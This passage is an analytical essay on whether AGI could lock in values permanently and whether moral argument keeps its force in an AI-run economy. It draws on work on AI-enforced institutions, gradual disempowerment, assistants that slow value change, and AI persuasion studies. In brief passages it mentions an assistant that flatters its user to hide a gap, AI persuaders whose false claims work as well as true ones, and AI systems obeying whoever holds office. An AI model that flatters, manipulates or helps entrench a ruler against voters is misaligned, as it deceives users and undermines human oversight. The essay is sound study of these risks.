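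Very long lives are the most obvious change. If Stalin could have copied his mind, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with versions of himself. But death may matter less to politics than this suggests. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if he didn't age, presumably because most lose power in some other way first.

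The design of successors seems more important. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences people choose, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were designed this way would have little need for secret police. A free society could also make its values permanent without meaning any harm, because each generation wanted the next to be good. If mothers in Ting Hsien could have chosen their daughters' preferences in 1880, the daughters might have been glad to have their feet bound. Adults might even alter their own minds. MacAskill imagines believers making their faith immune to evidence, and people facing social pressure to make their disgust at unpopular opinions permanent.

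Finnveden and his colleagues explain how an institution could enforce a set of values for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define roughly as AI that does every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The institution would first have to record its values in detail. An AI that had spent years discussing hard cases with the founders could later answer for them, whereas nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology. Copies stored in many places would survive fires and earthquakes. AI systems would also replace the soldiers and officials who have often joined coups.

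The enforcers might still change as they learned, so the institution could regularly reset them to a tested state and have several of them make each important decision. If three systems each err independently 1% of the time and the majority decides, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five systems, it will be wrong about once in 100,000. MacAskill suggests reloading the original AI to check its successors, as if Americans could consult James Madison about the constitution.

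The voting arithmetic works only if the errors are independent. Systems with the same design may make the same mistakes, and a clever but mistaken argument that convinced one of them would probably convince them all. The institution could avoid this by refusing to consider anything new. Finnveden and his colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay the same for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology altogether. Doing so would be safe only for an institution with no rivals.

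They make a claim about what is feasible and say much less about what is likely. They point out that an institution could protect basic rights, a ban on certain weapons, or democratic voting. A society that locked in elections and free debate could still change most of its other values.

MacAskill adds that a regime could become permanent in stages. A world government might secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, then another forty, with each term twice as long as the last. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". By the end of the seventh term the government would have ruled for 1,270 years. But if each term carries a 10% risk of failure, the chance of getting that far is only 48%, and the chance of lasting for ever is zero. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each term, the chance of lasting for ever is about 81%. To have a chance of lasting for ever, the government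 must therefore make each term safer than the last, even though a longer term gives more time for something to go wrong.

### If competition continues

The economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubted an earlier version of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book. He observed that immortality does little to guarantee stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last almost indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it decays as people modify it and the systems around it change. Immortality also doesn't end competition, since immortals could compete as fiercely as anyone else.

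Hanson thought MacAskill's argument required one power to take over the world. He found this remotely possible in only one of MacAskill's scenarios, in which a single AI system improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill's 2025 essay depends less on that scenario, because two countries could also bind themselves by a treaty that AI systems on both sides enforce. They would need a way to check that each side's systems were loyal to the treaty, and nobody has one yet.

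The two also disagree about the remedy. In his book, MacAskill recommends a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then debate its values, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible. He accepts that this means locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to limit competition for centuries could also freeze values, and he suspects that many people want such a power because they fear their own values would lose in open competition. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far. The six cases partly support him, though the petitions against the slave trade show that ordinary people make moral arguments too.

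In later writing Hanson has worried more about drift. He thinks the world's elites have merged into something close to a single culture, much like the illustration in which everyone copies the same hundred celebrities. He also thinks peace and wealth protect societies from the consequences of bad customs. In his view, selection has therefore weakened, and values change for reasons that have little to do with whether they work. His main example is the fall in birth rates. He expects insular religious groups that keep having large families to bring selection back eventually, much as in the example of couples with four children.

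AI systems might not escape selection either, because a system that wanted its copies and successors to keep its goals would have to spend time and money checking them. A rival that didn't care what its successors valued could skip the checks and put those resources into competing. Without the need for checks, competition would stop favouring one set of values over another, since a sufficiently far-sighted system could compete as hard as its rivals for now, whatever it valued, and use what it gained for its own goals later.

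Suppose the careless and careful systems start with equal resources, and the careless one's grow by 10% a year and the careful one's by 9%. The careless system will be two and a half times as large as the careful one after a century and nearly a hundred times as large after five centuries. By then its successors will hold many different values, and selection can act on those differences. Britain similarly lost control of its American colonies, but they spread its language and much of its law further than a more cautious Britain might have. However, checking might take very few extra resources, or the careful system might start out large enough to stop careless ones from growing.

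Present values could influence the distant future even under permanent competition, even if no one can predict which of them will survive. Animals still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite intense competition ever since.

### Morris's two futures

Morris does not expect conditions to settle in this century. When he extended his index of social development at the twentieth century's rate of growth, it rose from about 900 points to about 5,000 by 2103. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described this as four times as much change in a hundred years as in all the time since the Ice Age. He had said nine times a year earlier, but his figures give a little over four. He does not treat the projection as a forecast, and he notes that development has sometimes stagnated or fallen for centuries.

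In the 2022 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Morris called the choice "nightfall-versus-singularity". Nightfall is nuclear war or some other catastrophe that destroys civilisation. In the singularity, computing, genetics and nanotechnology transform people so thoroughly that the word "human" may no longer fit. He thinks the future cannot simply be the present with better technology. He compares this to telling an Ice Age hunter that the world economy would grow thirtyfold. It could not grow that much while people remained hunters. They had to become farmers, with villages, chiefs and new diseases, and lose almost everything they cared about.

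The publisher's summary of Morris's book says that as energy capture changes, today's most cherished values will very likely stop being useful. Morris is less definite in conversation, where he says nobody knows whether democracies or authoritarian states will make better use of new energy and AI. If China did best, he would expect other countries to copy it, as they once copied Britain, even taking up football. He also wonders how long people would go on thinking that everyone should have a say if algorithms clearly made better decisions than voters and politicians. Belief in democracy would then weaken because democracy was no longer useful, even if nobody had found a new argument against it.

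His theory also predicts that if nightfall came and the survivors of the catastrophe had to farm with muscle power again, hierarchy and the subordination of women would gradually return. This scenario would be the clearest possible version of the fifth test.

### What would stop the competition

Abundance alone does not end rivalry. Rich people still compete for status, high office and the best land, and states compete for security, which one state often gains at another's expense. Morris gives the example of fighter aircraft. If one country keeps a human pilot who reacts in milliseconds and another builds a machine that decides in nanoseconds, the second country wins, whatever treaty the first has signed. A country with such a rival must keep improving its technology and raising its output, however well it feeds its people. It also has reason to prefer whatever values make it better at building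 these machines.

So for the selection model, conditions would be settled only if something stopped the competition. One power might defeat or outgrow all the others. The major powers might agree on limits and have AI systems enforce them. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could take anything from anyone else. MacAskill thinks the last could happen in space, where whoever settled a star system first might keep it indefinitely. He admits that on Earth every such advantage has been temporary, as it was with castles, which protected their owners until attackers found ways to take them.

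In all three cases, war, diplomacy or military technology would end the competition, regardless of how well AI fed and housed people. Competition could end while many people were still poor, or continue in a world of great plenty. The timing would matter a good deal, because a power that won early, while most people still held values suited to fossil fuels and wage labour, could go on enforcing those values long after both had disappeared.

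## Whether moral argument would keep its force in an economy run by AI

People could go on arguing and changing their minds even if their institutions never changed, but their government would ignore them. Many eighteenth-century Britons thought slavery wrong for decades before Parliament acted, and most young Saudi husbands privately accepted working wives while few women had jobs. An economy run by AI could therefore weaken moral argument either because people stopped changing their values or because those in power no longer had to act when values changed.

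In most of the successful campaigns, the people making the argument had some leverage. British Dissenters gained votes in 1832, women did war work the government badly needed, and gay Americans had votes and money. Caged hens had no leverage themselves, but the Californians who took their side could vote.

### If nobody needs human labour

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove people's leverage over society without rebelling. People use this leverage deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also have influence simply because institutions depend on them. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so firms have to offer people something as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and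 even a dictator needs police who will obey him. On this account, states built schools and extended political rights largely because they needed educated workers and willing recruits.

If AI systems did all this work, a strike would cost an employer very little. A boycott would also hurt less, because consumers would have a smaller share of the money. Automated police would fire on a crowd if ordered to. The shift to AI could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a government that did so would fear falling behind other states. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people live comfortably, perhaps better than ever, but have less and less say in how society runs.

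Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare an economy run by AI to an oil state. A government funded by oil gets little return from investing in its citizens. One funded by AI would get even less, because it would not need them as workers either. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, stresses the risk that existing powers would become more entrenched and social change harder, as well as the risk of inequality between rich and poor people.

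Oil states give this argument only partial support. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests rights people won through leverage can survive when the state has another source of money. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and Norway's soldiers and police are still people, so its citizens have kept most of their leverage. No country has yet run a democracy in which nobody needs the citizens' work.

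*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms still needed people for a few essential jobs, those workers could have more bargaining power than most workers do now, much as a few hundred dockers can close a port.

### Votes, property, law and AI delegates

If people lose the leverage their labour gives them, the most obvious substitute is the vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue while deciding less and less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says.

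The example of pensioners has a further problem. Their votes count because officials and soldiers accept election results. If AI systems replaced those officials and soldiers, whether votes still counted would depend on whom the systems obeyed. Systems that reliably followed the constitution might protect voters better than human armies, which have often joined coups, but if the systems obeyed whoever was in office, that person could easily ignore an election.

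Property is a weaker substitute. People with shares in AI companies would have an income and some control over the firms, but most people own few shares or none. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the decline was slow, and the House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would prevent poverty. But citizens who had paid for the state would then depend on it, which would give the state leverage over them.

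Courts have sometimes helped people who could not win a vote. Taiwan's constitutional court ordered the legislature to allow same-sex marriage, and a federal court gave the women of Appenzell Innerrhoden their local vote. The authorities obeyed both rulings. But the law can protect people who have no leverage only while somebody enforces it against the powerful. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, people might no longer understand their rights well enough to claim them.

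They also suggest giving people AI delegates, which would argue and bargain for them as fast as other AI systems do. A delegate could give a cleaner representation that only large companies can now afford. But even a good negotiator can't do much for a client who has nothing to offer, so people would still need votes and property, though delegates would make both more useful.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that the outcome is avoidable and proposes keeping people economically relevant and strengthening democratic institutions. Kulveit and colleagues favour similar measures, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions, but expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps. Firms and countries gain more from evading a limit when it costs them more money.

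A delegate also has to know what its client wants today, which may not be what she wanted when it first got to know her.

### Assistants with an old picture of their users

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind modelled this problem mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). Every person in the model has a personal AI assistant. *V* stands for the person's values, *M* for the assistant's estimate of those values, and *E* for the values that would serve her best under present conditions. At each step, experience moves her values towards *E*, her friends move them towards the friends' average, and her assistant's advice, which is based on its estimate, moves them towards *M*. Her values also shift a little at random, and the assistant updates its estimate.

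Without the friends and the random shifts, the model is

change in *V* = *w*(*E* − *V*) + *α*(*M* − *V*)

change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*).

Here *w* is how quickly the person learns from experience, *α* is how much the assistant influences her, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant learns about her. If conditions change at a steady pace, her values eventually trail them by (*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*) steps. The table applies the equations with *w* = 0.05, the researchers' usual setting.

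| Assistant's influence, *α* | Assistant's learning speed, *λ* | Steps behind when conditions change steadily | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |

An influential assistant that learns slowly leaves her six times as far behind the world as she would be without it. She may not notice, because under steady change the assistant is never more than 1/*λ* steps behind her own values. In the third row, she is 120 steps behind the world, but her assistant is only 10 steps behind her, so it still seems to understand her well. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. An assistant that flatters her would hide even the small gap.

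In these equations, her values get permanently stuck only if the assistant stops learning altogether. If *λ* is zero and *α* is 0.5, she would move one-eleventh of the way to the new conditions and stay there. Tomašev and colleagues describe strongly influenced users as trapped after a large shock, but followed them for only 120 steps afterward. Under the simplified equations, those users would eventually catch up if conditions then stayed the same.

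The delay becomes more serious when people's values shape the conditions they live in. In an extended version of the model, institutions also move towards the population's average values at a rate *κ*. If technology alone would change conditions at speed *v*, they now change at

*v* / [1 + (*κ*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*)].

When *κ* equals *w*, conditions change at half their original speed if assistants have no influence, and at one-seventh if *α* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.1. The researchers call this "double stagnation". An odd consequence for democracy is that institutions that respond quickly to the public slow down more than those that ignore it.

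The proposed remedy is adaptive alignment, in which an assistant reduces its influence when its user's values poorly suit present conditions. Reducing influence doesn't work well alone, because the assistant keeps its old picture of the user and pulls her back once its influence returns. It also has to learn about her faster at the same time. In the simulation, the two changes together let the user adapt without being pulled back.

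An assistant could do this only if it knew which values suited present conditions, and in the model those are the right values to move towards. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is sometimes wrong. When Mississippi took the vote from most black men in 1890, a white Mississippian who still defended their rights held values that suited his surroundings badly. An adaptive assistant would have made it easier for him to accept his neighbours' view, while a stubborn one would have helped him keep his own.

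Nobody in the model gives reasons. People's values follow their experience, their friends and their assistants, so it is close to the mirror model with a delay added. It shows how assistants might slow a change of values, but not whether a good argument could still start one. The model also leaves out births and deaths. A girl who gets her first assistant at twelve has no old opinions for it to remember, so new generations would probably weaken the slowing effect.

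### When everyone asks the same adviser

Personal AI assistants could keep people attached to their different past views, while a single shared assistant could make them all agree. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. People tell an AI system what they believe, it learns from them, and they treat its answers as independent evidence. Because those answers partly repeat their own opinions, they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The system then learns from their increased confidence.

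In their mathematical version, a group of people try to estimate a number from noisy observations. Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and *b* the weight each person gives to the AI's. The loop feeds on itself when

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so each trip round the loop returns as much confidence as went in. The group finds the truth when the product is below 1. Slightly more trust pushes it above 1, and the borrowed confidence then grows with each trip and outweighs any new observations, so the group settles permanently on a false answer.

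Having millions of users may not make the threshold easy to cross, because Qiu and colleagues note that people and systems tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI took a simple average of its users' opinions, *a* would be 1/*n* and the product would equal *b*, so the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Fact-checking and any knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere would also work against the loop.

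The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played members of the public. Each held an opinion on a question such as whether population decline is good for the young. They consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's opinions. In one run, the group started in two camps and had almost completely converged after 200 rounds. The setup made agreement likely, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave the authority no knowledge of its own.

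Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In some cases, though, variety rose over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the system. A new version can also change who uses a chatbot and what for. People who type about fewer subjects have not necessarily come to share the same morals, so these data are weak evidence about values.

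Kulveit and colleagues see a different danger in AI systems that pass on ideas. Customs that ruined the people who held them have tended to disappear with those people, which has always limited how harmful customs could be. AI systems could keep spreading an idea even if it ruined people. A small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later systems, and other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

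### Opinions that fade

AI systems can also change people's minds directly. In the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about another topic. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

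The models' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Models limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Groups of persuaders that made more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI model raised it by 21.3 pence.

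A follow-up in September 2026 found that little of this lasted. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers gave the donors another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, neither kind of persuader had any detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers had registered their plans in advance for the original experiments but not for the follow-up.

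A value has to last long enough to affect what people do and what they teach their children. The donation of a few pence had no lasting effect by autumn, and most of the changes of opinion didn't last either, so I wouldn't count them as changed values. The opinion changes look more like the temporary ones that Kiley and Vaisey found in most survey answers. The remaining 1.9 points are harder to dismiss. American support for same-sex marriage rose by only about 1.7 points a year during its long climb, and although the two scales measure different things, people may talk to AI systems hundreds of times a year. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

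The experiments also provide little evidence about moral argument. The debaters had chosen proposals they expected to argue well, and each person heard the case for only one side. To find out whether better reasons are still more persuasive, researchers would need to have equally capable AI systems argue both sides of a moral question. If the systems were equally persuasive whichever side they took, opinion would move toward the side that ran more of them. The companies that supply the systems could also decide which causes to refuse, and deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. But cheap persuasion might also help a small campaign against a rich opponent, as cheap printing helped the abolitionists.

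### Would human control keep mistakes correctable?

Keeping humans in charge would not by itself ensure that a society could correct its mistakes. Someone who accepts the earlier points might still feel safe under human control, reasoning that human values have always changed, so humans can correct their mistakes, while AI systems with fixed goals cannot. That conclusion needs several premises, and none of them follows from human control.

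One premise is that human values will keep changing. In the past they changed because of new generations, new technology and new arguments. Longer lives could weaken the first of these causes, and a halt in invention could weaken the second. Judging by the DeepMind model, assistants could slow change further but would stop it completely only in an extreme case. Some change would probably continue, so this premise is the easiest to accept.

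The argument also depends on a society being more likely to correct a mistaken value than to abandon a sound one. Suppose that in each generation it has a 20% chance of giving up a mistaken value and a 10% chance of replacing a sound one with a mistake. In the long run it will be right two-thirds of the time, since 20/(20 + 10) = 2/3. If the two chances are equal, it will be right only half the time, however often its values change. If values merely drift, there is no reason to expect better than this second case. The first case requires people to find sound values easier to defend than mistaken ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about false claims is discouraging on that point.

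Slower change would make each mistake last longer, although these long-run proportions would stay the same. If every change became ten times rarer, a mistaken value in the first example would last fifty generations on average instead of five. The values people happened to hold when AI arrived would then matter much more.

Institutions must also act on the change, and the loss of leverage threatens this premise more directly than the others. "Human control" could mean control by eight billion people or by the owners of a few companies. If only a few people held power, everyone else could come to see that a practice was wrong and be unable to stop it. The rulers' own values might change too, but a small group's values can drift a long way by chance, and nobody outside the group could correct them. A society could act on the change through votes or courts, provided that the AI systems doing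 the work of government obeyed them.

Finally, people must still be able to undo the mistake. When the 1982 vote to suspend commercial whaling came, several species were close to extinction. If whalers had killed the last blue whale in the 1960s, the change in public opinion in the 1970s would have come too late to save that species.
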